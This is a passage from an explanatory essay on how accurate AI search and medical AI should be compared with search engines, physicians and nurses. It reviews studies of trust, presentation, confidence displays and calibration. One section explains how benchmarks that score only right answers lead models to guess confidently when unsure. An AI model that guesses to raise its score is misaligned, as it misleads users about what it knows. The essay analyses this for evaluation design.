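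Made-up user feedback had an even larger effect. Participants in the feedback group read that between 65% and 95% of users had found information on the topic helpful, or that between 5% and 35% had. The researchers drew these figures at random, yet trust was 0.21 points lower with the low figures. By contrast, Google's own explanation of AI search, in which the company acknowledged that the system could get facts wrong, had no effect on average.

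The evidence on links supports an absolute rule that any source a company displays beside a claim should support that claim. Comparing the AI with search results would not produce this rule, because a bare list of links makes no claims that need support. The case for requiring a lower error rate is weaker, because links also raise trust in correct answers.

### How often searches return AI answers

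Li and Aral separately measured how often Google searches return AI answers. In October and November 2024, they ran 11,372 real search queries in each of the seven countries where Google then offered AI Overviews. In the United States, 42% of the queries returned an AI Overview, compared with 33% in Brazil. Across the seven countries, AI answers appeared for 51% of health queries but 5% of shopping queries. They appeared for 49% of queries phrased as questions and 4% of those meant to reach a particular website. Questions made up two-thirds of the sample, so the overall figures probably overstate how often AI answers appear in everyday use.

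*The Rise of AI Search* repeated the audit in 2025 with identical queries and found that the US share had risen to 67%. Because the queries had not changed, the increase must have come from Google rather than from people's search habits. The share rose most for Covid queries, from 1% to 66%, though the audit included few of them.

AI answers to these Covid queries showed sources half the time, compared with 92% for other subjects. Li and Aral's experiment suggests that readers will trust an answer slightly less if it has no sources. They also lose the easiest way to check it, so their extra caution may not help them find the errors.

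### Conversation compared with plain text

Li and Aral changed the label on static text, while Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) changed how people received the information. Their *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* reports two preregistered experiments with 1,222 participants, in which the same information appeared as a Wikipedia page, a video of ChatGPT typing a reply, or speech from a voice assistant. Half of the texts contained errors, some of which were contradictions that a careful reader could spot without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed.

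People were worse at telling accurate texts from flawed ones when they listened to the voice assistant than when they read the static page. When they used ChatGPT, they showed no clear difference from the static page in the first experiment and did slightly worse in the second. Removing the brand names in the second experiment did not change the results, so the effect did not depend on the reputations of ChatGPT or Wikipedia.

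In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) found a clearer difference. They showed 405 people in Poland four health texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Two texts were true, including one that said vitamin C does not prevent infections. The other two were false, one promoting urine therapy and one claiming that 80% of patients with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated each text from 1 (definitely not credible) to 5 (definitely credible).

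| Average credibility rating | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

Participants found false texts more credible when they were presented as a ChatGPT conversation, but the format made no significant difference to how credible they found true texts. The conversation therefore made it harder to tell true from false. Participants still tended to doubt the false ChatGPT texts, whose average credibility rating was below the neutral point of 3. How often they used chatbots was unrelated to how credible they found the ChatGPT texts.

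The formats also differed in ways unrelated to conversation. The article had a photograph, and the forum post came from a username that suggested medical expertise. Because there were only two false texts, the size of the effect could be specific to those claims.

These results support a stricter standard when the chatbot replaces an article, but not when it replaces a forum. Suppose readers notice 40% of the errors in an article, 25% of those in a chatbot's reply and 15% of those in a forum post (these figures are invented). To leave readers with no more false beliefs than the article does, the chatbot would have to make 20% fewer errors than the article (0.60/0.75 = 0.80). To do no worse than the forum, it could make about 13% more errors than the forum (0.85/0.75 = 1.13).

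A developer could also change the format of answers. Anderl and colleagues cite research in which people found Wikipedia, ChatGPT and plain text equally credible when ChatGPT's conversational style was less noticeable. If that holds more widely, a rule that factual answers should appear as plain text might prevent some false beliefs without a more accurate model.

### Convenience and the feeling of success

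In the experiments on labels and format, participants read texts the researchers had prepared. When people use the tools themselves, the content and the effort differ as well as the presentation. *ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023) gave 48 people ChatGPT and 47 people Google for the same three tasks, each scored out of 10.

| Average score | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 10.00 | 8.19 |
| Task 2 | 9.81 | 9.74 |
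| Task 3 | 5.83 | 8.37 |
| All three | 8.55 | 8.77 |

The overall scores did not differ significantly, so ChatGPT would have roughly matched Google in a test that compared averages, though someone with only the third task would have done much better with Google. Current chatbots would probably score higher, but the same problem arises whenever a tool's strengths on some questions hide its weaknesses on others, unless people know which tool to use for which question.

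Chatbots can also make people feel more successful than they are. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which people completed 24 tasks with Microsoft's Bing Chat and its ordinary search engine. They did equally well with both, but with the chatbot they felt more successful and put in less effort. In another 2025 study that Yazan and colleagues review, people who relied mainly on chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several thought the chatbot was more reliable because its answers "sounded reasonable".

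If an AI is as accurate as search and saves time, a standard that required greater accuracy could deny users that benefit. But people who feel sure of a wrong answer have little reason to check it again, so they may believe it for longer. Measuring accuracy at the end of a task can't show whether they later correct the mistake.

People may trust a chatbot more than a search engine for reasons other than its fluency. In *Trusting the Search* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024), 21 people researched health questions with both ChatGPT and Google. The participants rated their trust in the information at 4.05 out of 5 for ChatGPT and 3.77 for Google. In interviews, some praised ChatGPT's clear structure, and ten complained about commercial content in Google's results. Another had looked up the academic references ChatGPT supplied, found them all wrong and trusted it less. The researchers did not check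 whether the health answers were right, so the extra trust in ChatGPT may have been deserved.

### Stated trust and actual belief

People's stated trust in a source can be a poor guide to how they judge its answers. Participants in Anderl and colleagues' experiments named online encyclopaedias as the most trustworthy of the three kinds of source, yet rated the same information as less credible on an encyclopaedia page than in a conversation. Sun and colleagues' participants trusted ChatGPT's information more but were no more inclined to use ChatGPT for health questions in future.

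Distrust may also have little effect on behaviour. In Li and Aral's experiment, participants spent an average of nearly a minute on an AI answer, and those who rated it one point lower spent only about one second longer, which is hardly enough time to check a claim.

Experiments that record people's beliefs or answers are therefore better evidence for setting a standard. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people judged factual claims before and after reading an AI's response, which was always correct. The share of correct judgements rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, a large gain, but a fifth of judgements still contradicted the AI's correct response.

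That experiment compared the AI with what people already believed, which is the relevant comparison for someone who would not otherwise have looked anything up. A correct response added 16.7 percentage points. A wrong response could at worst mislead everyone who had been right, a loss of 63.3 points. If people start out equally well informed on the questions the AI gets wrong, then an AI with an error rate of e leaves them better informed whenever

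(1 − e) × 16.7 > e × 63.3

which holds for any error rate below about 21%. For people with no other source, this tells against a strict limit on errors, unless the errors are much more harmful than the right answers are useful.

Coaching people to check an AI's answer may not help them much. In *Can You Tell Me?*, each participant answered a yes-or-no health question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. One group saw a false AI summary above the search results, alongside a chatbot that coached them to check sources without giving the answer. The coaching did not significantly increase the number of correct answers, partly because chatting took time that people could have spent reading the search results.

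Showing links to a range of views alongside an AI summary does not seem to remove the summary's influence. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) used mock search pages on four disputed health subjects, including raw milk and water fluoridation. Each subject had twelve results in random order: four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. The summaries still affected people's attitudes. This is closer to a test of a single answer's authority than Li and Aral's comparison of labels. But a change of attitude on a disputed subject is not necessarily an error, so the experiment supports a rule about how summaries represent disagreement more than a stricter limit on factual errors.

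## Showing users how confident the AI is

A confidence display can point users to the answers most likely to be wrong, whereas links, coaching and reminders to verify apply equally to every answer. If the display works, there is a case for allowing the AI more errors. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and its users notice a tenth of its errors, so they believe 9 wrong answers per 100. If a display led them to notice half, the AI could be wrong 18% of the time and users would still believe only 9 wrong answers per 100. Whether allowing more errors is safe depends on how well the displayed confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and on what users do when it is low.

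### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The table shows two invented systems that each answer 100 questions and attach one of three confidence levels to each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, calibrated system | Right, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 (95%) | 32 (80%) |
| 75% | 40 | 30 (75%) | 24 (60%) |
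| 40% | 20 | 8 (40%) | 6 (30%) |

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, weighted by each level's share of the answers. The calibrated system scores 0, and the overconfident one scores 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 10, or 14 percentage points.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The calibrated system in the table scores 0.79.

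A system can be perfectly calibrated yet have no discrimination. Imagine a third system that is also right on 76 of the 100 questions but states 76% confidence every time. Its calibration error is 0, but its confidence does not indicate which answers to check. A user with time to check 20 answers would have to choose at random and find about 5 of the 24 errors. With the calibrated system in the table, the same user could check the 20 least confident answers and find 12. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives a similar example and recommends that researchers put discrimination ahead of calibration when evaluating models.

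Discrimination also determines how many right answers an AI withholds when it declines to answer if in doubt. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUC of 0.71. To get its error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers, because many of them had the same confidence as wrong ones. With an AUC of 0.85 it would withhold about 28%, and it would need an AUC of at least 0.95 to withhold less than 5%. In the studies they reviewed, models answering factual questions mostly had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.85.

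They therefore want models to give doubtful answers with a hedge instead of withholding them, and would count only confident errors as hallucinations. The hedge should reflect whether the model would give the same answer if asked again, which a developer can measure without knowing the correct answer. This test would miss some errors, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time. The new definition also lets a company lower its hallucination rate without reducing errors, which is an improvement only if users treat hedged answers differently from confident ones.

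### Shoppers using an AI search tool

Two experiments show how users behave with and without a confidence display. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. In each of five tasks, participants had to pick whichever of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. Some used a traditional search engine that returned links. The others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, a current OpenAI model when the experiment took place in spring 2023. The tool answered in sentences and showed no sources.

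For the last task, the researchers chose a vehicle that the AI often got wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The AI tended to report the cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task specified seats down.

| | Traditional search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choices, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choices, last task | 93% | 47% |
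| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

People using the AI took half as long per task as the other group and were about as accurate on the first four tasks. On the last task, the tool gave 27 of its 51 users a wrong answer, and all 27 made the wrong choice. None of them asked again about the suspicious figure. The two groups rated the reliability of their results almost equally.

This is one of the few experiments that compare an AI directly with the source it replaces. A right answer from the AI raised users' accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, while a wrong one lowered it by about 93. By the earlier condition, (1 − e)g > eh, the AI would leave people better informed only if it erred less than about 3% of the time. Someone who values the 1.8 minutes saved on each task might accept a higher error rate. The threshold would also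 be higher for questions on which traditional search does worse.

In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool for three similar tasks. For one group, the tool marked each measurement green if the model had given it a probability above 50% and red otherwise. A second group saw only the red marks, and a third saw plain text. On the last task, where the tool's first answer was often wrong, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of the red-only group and 58% of the group that saw both colours.

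The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. The numbers below are for participants who asked for the whole comparison in their first query and then made a meaningful second query.

| | First answer right (second task) | First answer wrong (third task) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Coloured figures | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

Conditions in this experiment favoured the display. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for everything except the first query of the third task, so its errors came with low confidence and a second query produced the right figures. Real systems have to flag their own errors and miss many of them. The next table uses the experiment's follow-up rates (48% for flagged errors and 11% for the rest) to estimate how much extra error a display could justify if it flagged only some errors. It assumes that everyone who follows up discovers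 the mistake.

| Share of errors flagged | Errors that users discover | Error rate that leaves as many false beliefs as 10% with no display |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 10% |
| 20% | 18% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 29% | 12.7% |
| All | 48% | 17.3% |

The calibrated system described earlier, with an AUC typical of the models Yona and colleagues reviewed, gives its lowest confidence to half its errors. Displaying this confidence to users would justify an error rate of about 13% instead of 10%. Even perfect flagging would not justify doubling the error rate, because about half of the users ignored the red marks.

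### "I'm not sure, but"

Chatbots express doubt in words more often than in colours. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of hedge on 404 people in the United States, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot, four of them right and four wrong. For two of these groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

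People whose AI hedged in the first person got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those whose AI never hedged. People whose AI used impersonal hedges got 67.9% right, which was not significantly better than with no hedges. People without AI did best, at 74.2%, but the AI in the study was wrong half the time. An exploratory analysis separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong.

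| Share of participants' final answers that were right | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

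These figures support allowing AI a fairly high error rate. Compared with no AI, the AI that never hedged added 10.6 points when right and subtracted 31.7 when wrong, so it would leave people better informed if it erred less than 25% of the time. For the first-person group, averaging answers with and without a hedge, the gain was about 13 points and the loss about 17, which raises the limit to about 43%. Both limits are rough because there were only eight questions. Some of the improvement came on wrong answers that had no hedge (43.6% against 33.0%). Seeing the AI express doubt occasionally may have made people more careful in general, or the groups may have differed by chance.

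How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on how the AI words its confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's". Reliance differed by 32 percentage points between the last two phrases, though most speakers would struggle to say how "pretty sure" differs from "pretty confident". A developer who turns a calibrated probability into a sentence can therefore lose much of the calibration. Microsoft's guidance for designers includes first-person hedges and numerical ones such as "I am 60% confident that", but warns that they can backfire and should be tested with a product's actual users.

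### What models know and what users think they know

Without such signals, users have to judge an answer by how it reads. To measure how much they miss, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the probability a model assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see, with people's estimates of the chance that the answer was right. The 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5 and from Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions in subjects such as science, or answers from GPT-4o to trivia questions.

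| AUC | Model's own confidence | People reading its ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, GPT-3.5 assigned higher confidence to the right one about 75% of the time, but readers rated the right one as more likely to be correct only about 59% of the time. The models' confidence contained useful information about their errors that their explanations left out.

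Steyvers and colleagues also found what they call a calibration gap, the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, people thought the models were more accurate than they were. The researchers wanted a spread of confidence levels, so they included many hard questions, and the two models were right on only 55% and 50% of them. This probably widened the gap, because a participant who expected the models to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident. It does not explain the weak discrimination, because overestimating every answer equally leaves the AUC unchanged.

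In a second set of experiments, longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Each participant saw long explanations for some questions, with a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, and for others a short explanation or a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence. A company that made its answers longer could therefore lead users to believe more false answers, even if accuracy stayed the same.

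Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the ratings in which the explanation's wording matched the model's probability: "not sure" for low probabilities, "somewhat sure" for middle ones and "sure" for high ones.

However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could better tell which AI answers to doubt, but they had no better answers to give instead. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they followed the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Participants in the other two studies could search again or look elsewhere, and the signals improved their accuracy. Judging signalled errors more leniently therefore assumes that users still have another source. This is hardest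 to justify where the AI has replaced every source a person can reach, though even there a warning may stop someone from acting on a bad answer.

### Tests that reward guessing

If models can detect some of their own errors, developers could train them to decline to answer more often. OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination blames models' guessing on the tests that companies use to rank them. Nine of the ten popular tests it examined award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The tenth gives only partial credit for "I don't know".

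Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average. If it leaves those questions blank, it gets 60 right and none wrong, but it scores lower on an ordinary test, which counts only correct answers. Developers who train models to score well on such tests will produce models that guess.

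The paper's remedy is the kind of penalty for wrong answers described earlier. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, or 3 points when t is 75%. The guessing model in the example then scores 70 − 3 × 30 = −20, while the one that declines scores 60.

India's engineering entrance examinations already penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. The paper proposes that test makers build such penalties into the tests that companies already care about, because a few special tests of hallucination will not outweigh dozens that reward guessing. It also proposes that they tell the model the threshold, since otherwise no single model can be best for every penalty. An auditor could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check that the model declines to answer more often as the penalty rises. The model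 would never have to state a percentage for users to interpret.

If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, better scoring won't give it that ability. OpenAI's paper attributes guessing largely to incentives, while Yona and colleagues suspect that models often can't separate what they know from what they don't. They think most improvements in factual accuracy have come from models learning more facts. If they are right, a heavy penalty for wrong answers will mostly make models withhold many right ones.

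Results from the past year support both explanations. The recall test mentioned earlier, from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), also has a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Guessing therefore helps only when the model is more than 50% confident. At the test's launch in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). In 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 43 on its leaderboard. Fable 5.1 was right on 67% of questions, so it must have been wrong on about 24% and given no full answer to about 9%. It knew far more than the models of 2025, but when it did not give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one nearly three-quarters of the time.

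Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate shows that a developer can make wrong guesses rare, though the model may withhold some right answers as a result. On Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, the next-lowest rate after Google's models is 8%, from a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, presumably because it usually declines to answer when it doesn't know, rather than because it knows a lot. A trade-off between accuracy and avoiding wrong guesses could explain why Gemini 4 Carbon isn't the most accurate model, but companies' different priorities could also explain it.

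These scores measure whether a model abstains, not how confident it says it is. A model that rarely guesses wrongly might still be right only 70% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (November 2026) argues that developers should make calibration a primary target, and that expected calibration error is no longer a sufficient measure because AI agents now decide when to look something up, verify a result or ask for help.

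### Disclaimers and false alarms

A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is the easiest confidence display to provide, but it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones because it appears beside both. It may help someone decide whether to use the system at all, but not which answers to check. In Skitka's study, students followed just as many wrong instructions when every instruction carried the word "Verify" as they did without it. Such a notice may help a company's lawyers, who can cite it as a defence, more than it helps users.

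Kim and colleagues placed the hedges in their experiment at random, so the hedges carried no information either, yet they seem to have helped. Unlike a standing notice, they appeared on only some answers, which may have made them noticeable. Also, half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, so a person who checked had a good chance of finding an error.

With a more accurate AI, the same hedges would do more harm than good. First-person hedges raised the share of correct final answers by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If every error counts equally, a first-person hedge helps only when the AI's answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. The threshold is about 43% for impersonal hedges, which lowered the share by 11.7 points when the AI was right. For the calibrated system in the first table, a first-person hedge would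 help on answers with 40% confidence, make almost no difference at 75% and do harm at 95%.

Some confidence displays lower users' trust without helping them tell which answers to trust. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting lowered trust whether it marked high or low confidence. Spatharioti and colleagues found no such harm on their easy tasks, where accuracy was about the same with and without colours. Their display marked figures that users could quickly look up again, so a false alarm meant only the time for a second query. When a second source is slow or expensive, more people will discard a right answer that carries a warning.

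Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid expressing doubt. Participants who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none). Allowing more errors in hedged answers would give companies a reason to signal doubt, but they could abuse this by hedging everything.

A regulator could prevent this by limiting the error rate among answers without a warning and capping the share of answers that may carry one. With a cap of 20%, the calibrated system in the first table could put warnings on its 20 least confident answers out of 100. Of the other 80, 12 would be wrong, an error rate of 15% compared with 24% for all its answers. The error rate of the system that always states 76% confidence would not improve, because on average 24% of its answers without warnings would still be wrong, however it chose where to put them.

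## Medical answers: the accuracy people demand and the accuracy they get

Any limit on an AI's errors, including one that takes warnings into account, needs a number. In medicine, researchers have asked doctors, patients and the public how many errors they would accept, and they have usually accepted fewer from AI than from people.

### How many errors people say they would accept

A hospital radiology department in Copenhagen spent almost a year preparing to use an algorithm that looks for osteoarthritis in knee X-rays and sorts patients before a specialist sees the image. In a local expert's opinion, it got the first patient wrong. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team grew sceptical and then surveyed the department. At a morning meeting in February 2022, staff used a phone app to say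 what error rate they would accept from radiologists and radiographers reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then what rate they would accept from AI.

On average, the 44 people in the analysis accepted an error rate of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI. The survey was informal. Respondents included secretaries as well as radiologists, and everyone answered the question about people before the one about AI. The researchers excluded one participant, who would have accepted 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% and 8.4% and shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3.

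In an earlier study, human readers differed from experts on 10–14% of knees, and the same algorithm was wrong on 13%. The staff's limit for human error was therefore close to people's actual error rate, but their limit for AI error would have excluded this algorithm, which did about as well.

In *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) ran a larger survey and told respondents how well people currently perform. In spring 2025 they posted questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the other adults responded. The questionnaire described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain to refer, doing the same for sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each, respondents gave the largest number of cases that an AI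 should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

| Chest pain | Nurse's performance | Physicians' limit for AI | Public's limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, per 100 emergencies | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Referred, per 100 patients who don't need it | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups also demanded higher accuracy than humans achieve on the other two tasks. The public's limit for missed emergencies was zero, which is a purely absolute standard because it would be the same whether the nurse missed 16 or 2.

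Rasmus Arvidsson, a general practitioner who worked on the survey, points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI can avoid missing any disease by declaring everyone sick. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have an emergency. The nurse refers 678 people (84 who need it and 594 who don't) and misses 16. An AI that refers everyone misses nobody, but sends 900 people to hospital who don't need to go.

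An AI that catches 95 of the 100 emergencies and refers 70% of the other patients would catch 11 more emergencies than the nurse and make 36 more unnecessary referrals. To judge whether this AI is at least as good as the nurse, as a comparative standard requires, somebody has to decide how many unnecessary referrals are worth making to catch one more emergency. Many people would probably accept about three. But the AI exceeds both survey groups' limits on unnecessary referrals, so a regulator who applied those limits would reject it and keep the nurse.

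Specialists have strict expectations too. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* found that 64.1% of the eye doctors, dermatologists, radiologists and radiation oncologists it covered wanted an AI that screens for disease to outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% wanted the same of an AI that advises a specialist. The higher standard for advice makes sense even though a specialist can catch the AI's errors, because an adviser that makes the same mistakes as the specialist adds nothing. A screening tool that is only as good as a specialist still saves the specialist's time.

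### Whether the stricter limit is a bias

Some of the difference seems to come from people's beliefs about machines. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI, because they felt that to err is human. Most expected technology in healthcare to make no mistakes, and they asked why anyone would introduce an AI that did. A patient who refuses a more accurate AI because it isn't perfect leaves herself worse off, like the forecasters who abandoned a better model after seeing it err.

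Two of the women gave a stronger reason: an AI's errors are systematic, whereas a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. Shared errors don't change the average number of missed cancers, but they make second readings less useful. Lenskjold and colleagues note that approved medical algorithms are usually locked, so they read the same X-ray the same way on day 100 as on day one. Suppose a radiologist and a locked algorithm each miss 10% of cancers. If a second radiologist's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, only 1% of cancers get past both, while running the algorithm again still misses 10%. In practice the gap is smaller, because some cancers are hard for every radiologist to see. A hospital could also get most of the benefit by having a person do the second reading, without requiring the algorithm to be nearly perfect.

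Another reason is that colleagues may not recognise an AI's mistakes. The staff had years of experience of how people misread X-rays, but the Danish algorithm failed on the first patient "for no obvious reasons". The staff's error limit for AI was 60% of their limit for people. By the residual error formula, these limits would leave equal numbers of unnoticed errors if staff caught 40% of human errors and none of the algorithm's, or 50% of human errors and 17% of the algorithm's. Differences of that size are possible, but nobody in the department measured them. While the algorithm was being introduced, a specialist also read every image later, so most of its mistakes would have been found anyway.

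People also worry about who is responsible. Ploug et al. (2021) found that the Danish public cared most that physicians remain ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment, ahead of whether the AI can be explained or has been tested for discrimination. A lower error rate doesn't address this concern, because a patient harmed by an AI still needs someone to answer for it, however rare the error. A rule that names a responsible doctor or organisation would do more to address it.

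The double standard may also depend on how researchers ask the question. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI* had people with a disease of the retina rank combinations of features instead of setting a limit for each. They cared most about the error rate and whether the result was checked. They cared little whether a human or an AI made the decision or checked it. Some commented that hospitals should not use AI at all, but the rankings did not reflect that view.

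Respondents to the Swedish survey could demand an AI that never misses an emergency without giving anything up. The macular patients had to trade one feature against another, which is closer to the choice a health service faces. Their rankings support a comparative standard that includes checking. Lenskjold and colleagues take a similar position, saying that AI need not have a lower error rate than people if it maintains reasonable standards and helps short-staffed departments.

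### Accuracy against search engines, the NHS and physicians

In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024), Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada tested four search engines and seven language models on 150 health questions. The search engines answered 50–70% correctly and the models about 80%. Newer models probably do better.

The gap in accuracy doesn't show which source misinforms more people. Many of the search results failed because they did not address the question, and a reader who finds nothing is no worse informed than before. A model that answers every question and gets 80% right gets the other 20% wrong, so it could give more right answers than a search engine and also more wrong ones. That may be worse overall for someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine.

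Other tests leave out the source that AI replaces. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports that a fifth of the answers from five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, were "highly problematic". That rate would fail almost any absolute standard for medical advice, but it can't show whether people should go back to search engines, because nobody graded the search results in the same way.

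*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) offers a more direct comparison. It tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's advice line, on ten simulated cases. Both AI systems recognised all five emergencies, while the NHS checker underestimated one. The NHS checker made no mistakes on the other five cases, but the AI systems were sometimes too cautious and sent a patient with a kidney infection to emergency care. The AI systems were also faster, though their recommendations were sometimes unclear.

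This is the same trade-off as in the Swedish survey, with fewer missed emergencies and more unnecessary referrals. But five emergencies are far too few to measure it. A system that misses 45% of emergencies would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching five in a row. To show with 95% confidence that an AI misses fewer than 5% of emergencies, the limit Swedish physicians set, a tester would need to see it catch at least 59 in a row.

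#### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft compared AI with physicians on a larger scale. Its system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has a language model play a panel of doctors who jointly decide what to ask and which tests to order. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system starts with the patient's history and examination, orders tests based on what it learns, and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. Most earlier evaluations gave the AI all the facts at once, often with multiple-choice answers.

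The study, which Science published in October 2026, used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and a second group closer to what emergency departments usually see. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases. Physicians working alone reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

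The size of the AI's lead depends on what the physicians could use. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), described the AI as four times as accurate as physicians, who averaged 20% without references. In the Science paper, physicians had references, as they do at work, and the AI was 2.3 times as accurate. The lead might shrink again if physicians could consult a specialist, as they often would in a case this unusual, but Microsoft did not test specialist teams.

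The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary care. The AI was wrong on 20% of them and physicians on 53%, so the AI easily meets a comparative standard, although a 20% error rate would alarm most respondents in the Swedish survey. They may not realise how often doctors are wrong on hard cases, and an error limit that seems modest to them could rule out physicians too. Still, the simulation measured diagnoses rather than patient outcomes, and MAI-DxO got its information from case files, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly.

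### The Oxford trial

MAI-DxO selects the questions, but someone who types symptoms into an ordinary chatbot has to decide what to mention. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well people do this in a randomised trial published in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that doctors wrote ten detailed scenarios for the study, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants, in four groups, said what might be wrong and what the person should do, such as see a GP or go to A&E. Three of the groups used the chatbots GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to Healthcare Digital's *Oxford University*. The fourth group used whatever methods they liked, such as an internet search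 or their own judgement.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that models identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. When the 1,298 participants consulted the same models, they identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a drop of at least 60 percentage points. The group without chatbots did significantly better, identifying a relevant condition in about 47% of cases. People with and without chatbots were about equally good at choosing what to do.

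#### Where the knowledge was lost

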